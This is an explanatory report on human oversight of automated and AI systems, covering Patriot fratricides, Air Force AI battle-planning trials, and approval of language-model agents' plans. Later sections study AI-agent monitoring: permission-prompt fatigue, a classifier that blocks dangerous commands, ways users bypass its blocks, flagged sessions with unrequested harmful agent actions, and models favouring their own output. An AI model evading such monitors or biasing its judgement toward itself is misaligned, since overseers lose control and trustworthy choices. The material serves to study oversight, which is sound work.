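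The two rules give different results only for the 50 alarms on which the crew reaches no decision. A crew that always had time to decide would get the same results under either. If the crew has only the computer's information, requiring approval also reduces fire on real missiles and friendly aircraft in the same proportion. For example, if the crew approves every alarm it has time to consider, and 80 alarms are for real missiles and 20 for friendly aircraft, it will fire at 40 missiles and ten aircraft, which is no better than switching the system off at random half the time.

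One compromise would keep automatic firing for ballistic missiles, which leave the least time to decide, and require human approval for everything else. This would not have protected the F/A-18, which the system had classified as a ballistic missile. Another would allow automatic firing only during a saturation attack, when many missiles arrive at once. Hawley agrees that such attacks clearly require a high level of automation, since they could overwhelm operators who tried to control each engagement. The nine missiles in 2003 came over 30 days, so the crew at a battery might have been able to decide whether to fire at each one, but the accounts from that year do not show how often a crew could have done so in time.

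### What changed after 2003

The Air Force's first change after the F/A-18's loss was to stop Patriot batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The controlling authority had a wider view of the airspace than an isolated battery, but asking it took time, and Hawley says ballistic missile engagements are often too short for that to be practical. No more ballistic missiles came during the campaign, so the restriction's risks went untested. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

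The Army also added oversight to the chain of decisions that leads to a launch. It revised its training to include situations like those of 2003 and to show crews how to question the computer's classification. In Hawley's view, the most important change was accepting that the system could be wrong. But the Army did not substantially lengthen the training, and crew members still moved on before becoming proficient. Similar errors continued in operational tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script.

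Ding also mentions changes to Patriot's software and interfaces. He doubts that more experienced operators could have reduced the risk much in 2003, because the identification problems left them so little time and information. This is convincing for the Tornado, but an expert director might well have known that making the launchers ready would fire one. Ding traces the deeper problem to the Army's practice of asking for operators' views only when a system was nearly complete and expensive to change. A designer who learned at that stage that making the launchers ready could fire one might change the training manual, even though changing the control would be safer.

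The senior officer who reviewed the RAF board's findings recommended that every aircraft check its IFF with a control authority after take-off. Another recommendation was to modify the Tornado's equipment so that every type of IFF failure triggered a cockpit warning. Both changes would give people a chance to correct the IFF information before a Patriot crew had to rely on it.

Recent losses show that forces still misidentify friendly aircraft, but these losses do not show whether the changes to Patriot work. Toropin's *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, but does not attribute the losses to Patriot. On 4 December 2026, an American aircraft brought down a US F-16. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting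 Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes that incident to many problems, some of them systemic.

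## US Air Force trials of machine-generated battle plans

In a series of US Air Force trials that began in April 2025, computers produced more answers than anyone could have checked, whereas the Patriot crews had too little time to check even one. In each trial of the series, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), software companies and a team of military programmers spend two weeks in Las Vegas building planning tools. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces from a control centre, then try the tools in a simulated conflict.

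### What a course of action contains

A course of action is a plan for reaching a commander's goal with particular forces, routes and times. In the Air Force release *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who leads the team behind the trials, gives the example of a bomber that may be able to approach its target from several directions. Each direction has its own risks and may require different refuelling, reconnaissance or attacks on air defences. One course of action might send the bomber in from the north at dawn, with a tanker waiting over the sea. Another might send it from the west, where it needs no tanker but has to pass a missile battery.

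The people running the trials set the problems by writing the scenario and the commander's intent, a short statement of what the commander wants to achieve. In July 2025, when a tasking order came in, the software copied the order and produced a ranked list of suitable weapons, often with reasons. The battle manager then chose from the list. A participant described this sequence to DefenseScoop for *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025).

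The Air Force does not use HACT, but this arrangement would score about (1, −1, 2), the same as the flight-planning tool that offered pilots a route without being asked. That tool offered one route at a time, while some of the battle managers' tools produced hundreds of options for each problem.

### Five trials

Almost all the published figures come from the Air Force. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) covers the April 2025 trial, and *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (U.S. Department of War, 2025) covers the July 2025 trial. Two later releases by Henley, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* and *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, cover the trials of May and July 2026.

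| Trial | Software's task | Crews | Time | Options | Judged valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Recommend what to do about a target or other object | US and Canadian | Decisions seven times faster | Three times as many valid ones | Errors similar to people's |
| July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | US | Under 10 seconds | 30 times as many as people alone | About 70% for one company. Errors similar to people's |
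| September 2025 | Generate complete courses of action | US, Canadian and British | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes for people | Not published | 97% for the best tool, 48% for people |
| May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | US Air Force and Space Force | Five or six taskings in the time one had taken | Not published | Not published |
| July 2026 | Recommend actions and generate courses of action | US Air Force and Space Force | Not published | Not published | Not published |

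The trials also differed in what they compared. In April 2025, crews worked through one scenario without the new tools, then a similar one with them, so practice could explain some of the improvement. The July 2025 trial compared people working alone with people using the tools. The headline result from September 2025 compares the machines' plans with people's plans. For May 2026, the only published comparison is one captain's recollection of how long a tasking had taken a week earlier. The July 2026 trial again included runs with and without the companies' software. Air Combat Command's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026) shows researchers analysing the operators' workload, but the Air Force has released no figures from the trial.

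Even the speed figures for July 2025 are hard to reconcile. Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team, said that people took about 16 minutes to produce three courses of action, while the software took about eight seconds to produce ten. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that the software produced 400 times as many plans per second. Ohlund put the gain at sixteenfold. Both could be right if they cover different parts of the work. A sixteenfold gain would cut 16 minutes to one, and the software's eight seconds could be part of that minute. But Ohlund was describing how fast the machines made recommendations, and the Air Force has not explained how it measured either figure.

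### Plans that would not have worked

General Claude also said that the plans from July 2025 "weren't necessarily completely viable". In an example reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the software might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud, which can hide the target from the sensor. A battle manager could easily overlook this mistake because the weapon otherwise suits the target. General Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in checks, and expected that, for the foreseeable future, a person would have to review the plans.

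According to the official release, the software was about as accurate as people. This doesn't contradict the general, since people under pressure also produce unworkable plans.

According to Ohlund, fixing one algorithm would have raised the valid share of one company's recommendations from about 70% to more than 90%. A single fault therefore caused at least two-thirds of that tool's invalid recommendations. A checker who knows that the tool ignores cloud can reject every infrared option on a cloudy day, but one who doesn't know may approve any of them, and might even be reassured by seeing several similar options on the list.

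The best tool did much better in September 2025, when 97% of its plans were judged valid, but this does not show that developers had fixed the earlier problem. The task was different, and the simulation did not fully include weather. Staff announced its effects themselves, for instance by closing an airfield, and the crews worked around them. The trial is therefore little evidence of whether the software could avoid choosing an infrared weapon for cloudy conditions. Ohlund reported no hallucinations (output that a model invents), while one participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some results as "about 80% solutions" that gave people a starting point. Without the share of valid plans from either 2026 trial, nobody outside the programme can tell whether the improvement lasted.

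### The best tool against people outside their training

Ohlund gave several caveats about the gap between 97% and 48% in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately taken the crews beyond their normal training. Most had experience of air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare, such as protecting a drifting Navy vessel, and the crews had an hour to solve them. One crew member was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Both the people and the software had about 20 pages of background material, but the people often forgot or misremembered it under pressure.

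The company behind the best tool had also put all the data into a consistent form, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for its software. Some of the 97% therefore reflects human work done before timing began. An equally fair test might have given the crews a tidy summary of the same material.

Picking the best of several tools after the test also inflates the result. If seven tools are equally good, each producing valid plans 85% of the time, and judges check 30 plans from each, the top tool will score about 93% on average by luck alone. Luck of that size could not explain a lead over a score of 48%, but the winner would probably do somewhat worse in a second test.

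The Air Force itself judged which plans were valid, and experts can disagree about validity. In *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), four qualified military planners graded the same planning work against a list of narrow pass-or-fail requirements. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.42, where 1 is perfect. If the Air Force's judges disagreed as much, the share of plans judged valid could change noticeably with a different panel. It would help to know how many judges there were and whether they knew which plans came from a machine.

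Officials drew broader conclusions than these measurements support. Colonel Jonathan Zall said the July 2025 trial "proved human-machine teaming is no longer theoretical". Ohlund said the September results underscored AI's potential to make decision-making faster and more accurate. The published figures show that software can propose plans very quickly and, in one case, with few errors, but they do not include the number of invalid plans that crews accepted from the software. To measure that, the organisers could plant flawed options in the lists and count how many the crews chose. The airline pilots' Case 3 was a small test of this kind.

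Ohlund said none of the September tools was ready for operational use, and generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

### Three hundred options for each problem

In July 2025, two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions for roughly 20 problems in an hour. That averages about 300 solutions and three minutes per problem.

Suppose a battle manager needs 30 seconds to check one option. Checking all 300 would take two and a half hours, and checking the options for all 20 problems would take 50 hours. In three minutes, the battle manager could check six options, or 2% of the list. Ten people sharing the work without overlap would still need 15 minutes per problem.

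A battle manager who only wants a workable plan has a much easier job. If 70% of the options are valid and the faults are scattered at random, the manager will find a valid one after checking 1.4 options on average, which takes about 43 seconds. Most of the other 298 options then have no use. A long list is useful only if a person or program can pick out the better options. If the faults share a cause, as they seem to have in one company's tool, the first six options could all be wrong for the same reason.

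Making the software faster would now save little time. Using the September 2025 figures, suppose the software produces ten complete courses of action in one minute and each takes two minutes to check. The total is 21 minutes, slightly longer than people needed to write their own plans, though those would need checking too. Cutting the software's time to eight seconds would save 52 seconds, while checking five plans instead of ten would save ten minutes.

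The May 2026 trial offers some support for this. Captain Adam Sochia said one tasking had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour without the tool, and they could now complete five or six in that time. Each tasking still took about ten minutes. If the three tools were as fast as those in September, they took less than three of those minutes, and people presumably spent most of the rest reading, checking and choosing.

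### Who shortens the list

In July 2025, the software ranked its own recommendations by the commander's intent and the changing situation. A crew with three minutes and 300 options will look at the top of the list, so the ranking determines which options the crew considers. For example, if the battle manager looks at six, the ranking has in effect excluded the other 294.

The software did much of the comparing of finished options, but HACT does not record this well. The decider score remains 2 because only a person could approve a plan. An investigator who asked why a crew had chosen a risky attack would need to know which safer attacks the software had ranked below it.

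Colonel Ohlund expects computers to do more of this. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, Ohlund describes a person "on the loop" as one who makes final decisions after the computer has made all the recommendations and done the "triaging, prioritizing and sequencing". The phrase often means management by exception, but in Ohlund's version a human still gives approval and the computer does most of the work leading up to it.

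Commanders have always relied on others to narrow their options. Ohlund compares the software to a staff officer who packages options for a general, and wants it to present "the highest quality menu of decisions". The comparison is reasonable, but a general can ask a staff officer what was left out and why. A ranking tool needs to provide the same information, for example by showing the best option it rejected and the criterion that counted against it.

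The list can also lose options before complete plans are ranked. In May 2026, one tool recommended actions against a target, a second matched weapons or other capabilities to those actions, and a third added the supporting forces. If the first tool does not recommend jamming a radar, the second will not match a jamming aircraft to that action. Errors can also build up from one tool to the next. If each tool is right 90% of the time, the errors are independent and any one of them spoils the plan, about 73% of the plans will be sound (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

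A shorter list could include plans other than the highest-scoring ones, since the top six may all be versions of the same northern attack with slightly different timings. Smith and colleagues suggested showing pilots the best route on each side of a storm, and a battle-planning tool could likewise show the best attack from each direction. The crew would then compare plans that differ substantially, though somebody would still have to decide which differences matter.

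### Experiments with language models

The Air Force has published little about how the companies' tools work. Researchers have described their own military planners, some of them built on large language models, in more detail.

An early example, *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo a mission, a description of the terrain, a list of forces and extracts from military doctrine. The model produced several courses of action within seconds, and a person could pick one and ask for changes in ordinary language. In a modified version of the video game StarCraft II, where the mission was to cross a river and destroy the enemy, the system developed sound plans faster than the comparison methods. But the human feedback consisted of the same two prepared instructions each time, one of which sent both aviation units against the enemy's aviation. The experiment could therefore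 test whether the model improved a plan when corrected, but not whether a commander would notice what needed correcting.

COA-GPT simulated a plan several times after a person had approved it. Simulating plans before approval could do some of the checking, and *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes an unfinished US Army system meant to let commanders explore courses of action this way during live operations. But a filter based on simulation scores could remove the plan the commander wanted. COA-GPT's game gave 10 points for each enemy unit destroyed, deducted 10 for each friendly unit lost, and gave further points for crossing bridges. If one plan destroyed 12 enemy units and lost eight, while another destroyed six and lost one, and both got the same number of units across, the second would win by 50 points to 40 before bridge points, although the mission was to destroy all the enemy's forces.

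Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested language models on an earlier planning step, which people did in the DASH trials. In this step, a military staff works out what the problem is before anyone proposes a solution. The researchers gave 20 models ten invented crises, each with ten to twelve documents, and graded their written analyses against 1,257 requirements. The best model met 62%. The main group of 16 models included 58% of the required points that a single document stated outright, but only 33% of those they had to infer. The study had no human analyses for comparison, so these scores cannot show whether a military staff would have done better.

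About 60% of the failures were outright omissions. The models were weakest at identifying what the commander would need to know before deciding, and met only 31% of the requirements there. In one scenario, US forces had to protect civilians in Cuba while keeping that operation separate from plans for regime change, which still needed a political decision. If an analysis left out that restriction, planning software could produce hundreds of options that mixed the two operations, and a battle manager who saw only the options might not know anything was wrong.

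## Language-model agents that propose plans for approval

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act, such as a web browser or a program for running code. Many agents first show the user a plan, which the user can change before approving it. Unlike the software in the Air Force trials, whose work ended with the plan, an agent also carries out the plan, so an error the user misses can quickly lead to an unwanted purchase or a deleted file.

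*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a free research prototype from Microsoft that makes each stage of this process visible. For example, an employee might ask it to book a seat on tomorrow's shuttle to work.

1. Clarifying. A coordinating program, the Orchestrator, checks whether the request is clear. If not, it asks a question, such as which pick-up point the employee uses.
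2. Drafting. The Orchestrator writes a plan as a list of steps in ordinary language. It assigns each step to an agent that browses the web, writes code or handles files, or to the employee.
3. Approving. The employee can rewrite steps, type a comment or ask for a new plan. Nothing runs until the employee accepts one.
4. Acting. The agents carry out the steps while the employee watches the browser. The employee can pause them, pick a different seat by hand and let them continue.
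5. Replanning. The Orchestrator keeps checking progress. If the plan no longer works, perhaps because the shuttle is full, it drafts another and waits for approval again.
6. Reporting. The Orchestrator gives a final answer, and the employee can look back through the agents' actions or ask about them.

Some actions need separate approval. The developers labelled each kind of action by whether it can be undone. Uploading a file always needs the user's approval, and scrolling never does. Clicking a button is only sometimes reversible, so another language model judges whether a particular click needs approval.

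### Magentic-UI's features and the three roles

Mozannar and colleagues do not use HACT, but its definitions suggest these scores.

| Feature | Who does what | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the plan | The Orchestrator drafts, and the user edits or comments | Generator −1, or 0 if the user changes a lot |
| Accepting the plan | Nothing runs until the user accepts | Decider 2 |
| Pausing, asking and replanning | The Orchestrator moves the work along and asks for help. The user starts the task and can pause it | Moderator −1 |
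| Risky actions | The agent waits for approval | Decider 2 |
| Other actions | The agent acts unless the user interrupts | Decider 1 |

The decider score can therefore change from one click to the next, and for many clicks a language model determines which score applies. That model does some of the moderator's work, since it controls when the user is asked to decide. If it misclassifies a button that completes a purchase as harmless, the user has to notice and interrupt in time.

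The Orchestrator's requests for help also depend on judgement, unlike the timed prompts in the vehicle-scheduling experiments. Its instructions tell it to do its best with the other agents before asking the user. The developers chose this wording through informal testing because they had no data showing when an interruption is worthwhile.

When an agent asks for human input matters more as tasks get longer. OpenAI reports that its GPT-6 Astra model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. Few people will watch a browser for that long, so users depend on the agent to call them back when they are needed.

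### Simulated users and real ones

To measure the value of a person's help, Mozannar and colleagues had a second language model play the user. They used 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions can require web searches, reading files and running code. Magentic-UI answered 30.3% of them correctly by itself and 51.9% with a simulated user that had extra information about each question, including a plan written by a person. It asked this user for help on only 10% of the questions.

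Some of the gain may have little to do with planning, because the simulated user supplied the final answer on the 18% of questions where Magentic-UI produced none. If all those answers were right, they would account for 18 of the 21.6 percentage points gained. Mozannar and colleagues call the results a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real users can step in whenever they like. But real users seldom have a correct plan to consult, so their feedback could easily be less valuable.

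Twelve people also tried the prototype for an hour. They ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes, and working out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. They usually edited the plans to add their own preferences, which the agent could not have known. Half thought approval was unnecessary for adding an item to a shopping basket, though several wanted to approve payments. Four wanted a third choice besides approving or refusing an action.

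One participant noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website but decided to trust the answer anyway. Magentic-UI gave users plenty of ways to intervene, including pausing the agent and correcting it by hand, but intervening takes effort, and a slightly wrong aquarium price may not seem worth the trouble.

### What happened when people edited plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested two kinds of user involvement separately. In a simulation, 248 people recruited online did six everyday tasks with an agent. One group could edit the agent's plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. Another could supervise the plan's execution by approving each action, giving feedback or specifying a different action. A third group could do both, and a fourth could do neither. Each group had 60 to 64 people.

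In HACT, editing the plan moves the generator role from −2 towards 0, and supervising execution moves the decider role from −2 to 2 for each action. The researchers deliberately chose three tasks for which the agent's first plan was flawed and three for which it was correct.

| Average result | Neither | Supervised execution only | Edited plans only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan quality (1–5) | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
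| Correct results, all six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Correct results, exchanging currency | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Correct results, setting alarms | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Correct results, planning a trip to Japan | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

Editing lowered the overall quality of the plans, and neither kind of involvement significantly changed the overall share of correct results. The three tasks in the lower rows help explain why.

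The currency task required two exchanges, but the agent's plan put both in a single step. Since the agent carried out only one action per step, it always missed one. People who could edit the plan could fix this by splitting the step, but only about one in nine got a correct result. Those who noticed the missing exchange during execution could no longer add a step.

For the alarms, the plan was already correct, and editing made it worse. Across all the tasks, people used the button to delete a step 394 times, to add one 183 times and to split one 126 times. Some complained that the plans were too detailed. They may have deleted details the agent needed, though He and colleagues did not test this.

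The Japan plan was also correct, but while executing it the agent often selected an itinerary that conflicted with the request. Supervising execution raised the success rate from about 5% to 22%, so most people still missed the conflict or failed to correct it.

Editing raised the success rate by about 11.5 percentage points on the currency task and lowered it by about 13.5 on the alarm task. If these tasks were typical, which they may not be, letting people edit would raise the overall success rate only when more than about half of the first plans were flawed. The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, which current models far surpass. A better agent should produce fewer flawed plans, so editing should help less often and do harm more often. But users can still add preferences that are impossible to predict, and the experiment's fixed tasks gave them no reason to do so.

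### Trust in a plan that looks right

He and colleagues expected that involvement would help people judge when to trust the agent. They asked participants whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. They counted trust as calibrated when a person trusted a plan with the top quality rating or distrusted any other plan. On average, trust was calibrated in about 50% of cases in all four groups. Someone who trusted every original plan would also score 50%, because half of those plans had the top rating.

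This measure is imperfect, though, because a flawed plan can still work and a good one can fail. The table covers the 63 people who could neither edit nor supervise. The share who trusted each plan is calculated from the researchers' calibration scores.

| Task | First plan | Trusted the plan | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Paying a credit card | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
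| Booking a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Setting alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Booking flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Planning a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

People counted as miscalibrated if they trusted the credit-card plan, although it usually worked, and as calibrated if they trusted the Japan plan, although the trip nearly always went wrong. Comparing trust with success rates is more telling. Trust stayed between 79% and 94% while the success rate ranged from 0% to 98%, so reading the plan apparently gave people very little idea of what would happen.

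He et al. blame the plausibility of the plans, all of which were clearly laid out and covered most of what the user had asked for. *IdeaTaste* (2026) points to a similar problem in a harder kind of planning. It compares research proposals by six language models with papers that scientists published later. Expert reviewers, who did not know which proposals came from a model, rated the models' proposals below the human papers. The difference was smallest for presentation and largest for expected success. Users who judge a plan by how well it reads are therefore relying on the quality where models come closest to people.

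### How often people approve and interrupt

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from late 2025 and early 2026 to show how people supervise Claude Code, the AI company's programming agent, in their own work. At that time, Claude Code asked by default for permission before each action, but users could choose to approve everything automatically.

New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, did so in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more. They stopped Claude Code in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

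Anthropic thinks experienced users move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but a higher interruption rate does not by itself show closer attention. A person who approves each action can refuse a bad one at the prompt and has little need to interrupt, whereas with automatic approval, interrupting is the only way to object before the agent stops. People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who gave up after ten, so the figures do not show how any one person changed.

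The agent did much of the moderating itself. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reasons for asking were quite different from people's most common reasons for interrupting.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
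| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

When Claude Code offers a choice of approaches, it brings the user into the decision while several options are still open. When a user interrupts to supply missing context, the agent has already started work without information it ideally would have asked for. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Claude also classified the reasons for these stops and interruptions, because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the conversations.

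### Why a high approval rate says little

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users were approving 97% of permission prompts by August 2026. Anthropic suggests that many were clicking by reflex. The approval rate alone is not enough to establish this, because it also depends on how many of the prompts deserved refusal.

Suppose 1,000 approval prompts include 30 dangerous ones that a user should refuse. A careful user who refuses exactly those 30 and a careless user who refuses 30 at random both approve 97% of the prompts, but the careless user catches on average only about one of the dangerous ones. To tell the two users apart, a researcher has to know which prompts were dangerous.

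Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This could mean people read plans more carefully. A plan also gives them more to disagree with, and they may reject one just to ask for changes. Most single commands are routine, and many users would need to look them up to judge them.

Anthropic then commissioned a test that could measure whether people check what they approve. A research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work with the agent. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous would run if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused.

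Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Repetition probably dulled their attention, but it may not explain the whole drop, because the testers who got that far may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. In ordinary use, people see far more prompts than this. A later usage report by Anthropic puts the average time with Claude Code at 20 hours a week.

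### Software that approves the agent's actions

Anthropic compared the testers with auto mode, in which a separate program, the classifier, checks each action and blocks those that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it had allowed, so requiring commands to pass both checks would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Having people approve every command as well would have raised the share stopped by less than one percentage point, while constantly interrupting them.

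The comparison omits how often the classifier blocked harmless commands in the same test. This matters because a filter that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command but be useless. The testers had none of their own code at stake, so they may have been less careful than someone working on a company's database, but they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, but even doubling the testers' 13.6% catch rate would leave them far behind the classifier.

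Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison is much weaker evidence than the experiment with planted commands, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

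In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers. For ordinary actions, the decider score moves from 2 to about 1, because the agent acts unless the user interrupts. A classifier can also block actions. The user can overrule many of its blocks, but the classifier never approves some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address. The user must leave auto mode or run the command by hand to perform them. A score of 0 fits those actions better, since both the user and the classifier can block them. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

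Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is sensible, but the experiment suggests that people will review these changes better if they have not already clicked through 50 harmless prompts.

### Combining people and AI, before agents

Before agents became common, researchers had reason to doubt the value of human approval. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. For each experiment, they compared people and AI working together with whichever of the two did better alone.

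They measured the difference with Hedges' g, which expresses a gap between averages in standard deviations. Overall, the combinations did worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.23). In decision tasks, where people chose among given options, g was −0.27. If scores had a standard deviation of ten points, that would be an average gap of 2.7 points. In creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, g was +0.19. The difference between the two kinds of task was significant, but the gain in creation tasks was not (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.48). Only about a tenth of the comparisons involved creation.

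These results are now mainly of historical interest because AI systems have changed so much. In a typical decision experiment, a person saw an AI's recommendation and then made the final choice. For the pair to outperform either one alone, the person had to know when to overrule the AI, and people were often poor at this. Someone approving an agent's plan faces the same difficulty, but an agent can also ask questions, revise the plan and carry it out.

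*AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that updates itself as new studies appear, found a similar pattern in more recent and almost entirely different experiments. People did better with AI than without it, but the combination did not beat the better of the two. Results were better when people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different sub-tasks, both in the comparison with people alone (p = 0.005) and in the comparison with the better partner (p = 0.031).

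This comparison across studies supports the idea that how the work is arranged matters, but tasks that divide neatly may be easier for other reasons. A stronger test would randomly assign people to divided and undivided versions of the same task.

### Choosing experiments and judging proposals

Two studies from 2026 suggest that an agent can be good at finding a solution step by step but poor at judging proposals. Both concern research, where choosing a bad plan can waste weeks.

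In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models eight machine-learning problems, such as selecting data to train a language model. The model under test described an experiment, a separate coding agent ran it and reported the score, and the model used the result to design the next one. The model could use up to 40 hours of processing on one high-end AI chip. Twenty-four human experts worked with the same coding agent and limits, but without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. The researchers compared each model with the best human attempt at each problem.

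The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the human baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A ratio of 2 would mean, for example, that the model needed 20 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40. Runs cost an average of $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research, both written by a model. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only 92 pairs of proposals with a clear difference in score and a confident rater. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preference on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers.

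| | TasteVal | TASTE |
|---|---|---|
| The model's task | Design a series of experiments | Pick the better of two written proposals |
| Feedback | A score after each experiment | None |
| Standard of success | Performance on data the model has not seen | Experienced researchers' preferences |
| Best model | 2.3 times the human baseline | 60%, against 77% for people |

Feedback probably explains much of the difference. In TasteVal, a model gets feedback on a poor choice and can try something else. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the human baseline to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop was not statistically significant. The comparison also put the model at a disadvantage, because the experts had worked with the scores.

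Even with feedback, the models had trouble deciding which results mattered. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied from run to run, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

TasteVal measures whether the experiments worked, while TASTE measures agreement with people. A model would therefore lose points on TASTE for disagreeing with the researchers, even if it turned out to be right. People have a natural advantage in predicting other people's preferences, so the gap between 60% and 77% may overstate how much better they are than models at recognising good research.

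TASTE is also small. With 92 pairs, Fable 5's 60% agreement has a margin of error of about ten points, so it may have done little better than guessing. On 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, it agreed with the researchers 69% of the time. If those 74 are among the 92, it agreed on only about four of the remaining 18, where both proposals answered the same question. Eighteen pairs are too few to support a conclusion, but an agent choosing among several plans for one request faces this kind of comparison. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that on such pairs models pay too much attention to how well a proposal answers the question.

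A user approving an agent's plan, much like a judge in TASTE, gets one look at a description and sees no results. He and colleagues suggest that agents for everyday tasks first simulate the plan, so that the user can see the outcome before deciding whether to get involved.

### One agent that both proposes and chooses

An agent could also draft several plans and select one itself, so that nobody has to read them all. This gives it the generator's role and much of the decider's, even if a person approves the plan it selects. This works only if the agent judges its own drafts fairly.

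The research group Epoch AI tests models on work its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In a later round, which Hong (2026) described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better work by people.

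Suppose a user and an agent each draft a plan for 100 tasks, and the user's plan is better for 60 of them. A chooser who recognises the better plan 80% of the time, whoever wrote it, will pick the better plan for 80 tasks. An agent that always prefers its own plan will do so for only 40, fewer than the 50 expected from tossing a coin. This bias matters less if the agent compares only its own drafts, but then it can't pick a better plan that the user might have written.

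People can similarly favour a plan they see early, as some of the airline pilots seemed to. If an agent favours its own draft and the user sees that draft first, both could therefore make the same mistake.

Having a separate program choose between plans may help. Claude Code's classifier does not write the plans it checks, and it catches most dangerous commands. But it looks for known kinds of harm, which is easier than deciding which of two safe plans is better. A second language model might also share the first one's preferences, especially if the same company trained both.

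The right remedy depends on why models prefer their own work. If they recognise it as theirs, hiding who wrote each plan should reduce the bias. If they overrate qualities that their own writing has, such as thoroughness or a tidy layout, hiding the author will not help. A researcher could separate these explanations by having a model rewrite the human plans in its own style without changing their content, then asking it to choose again.
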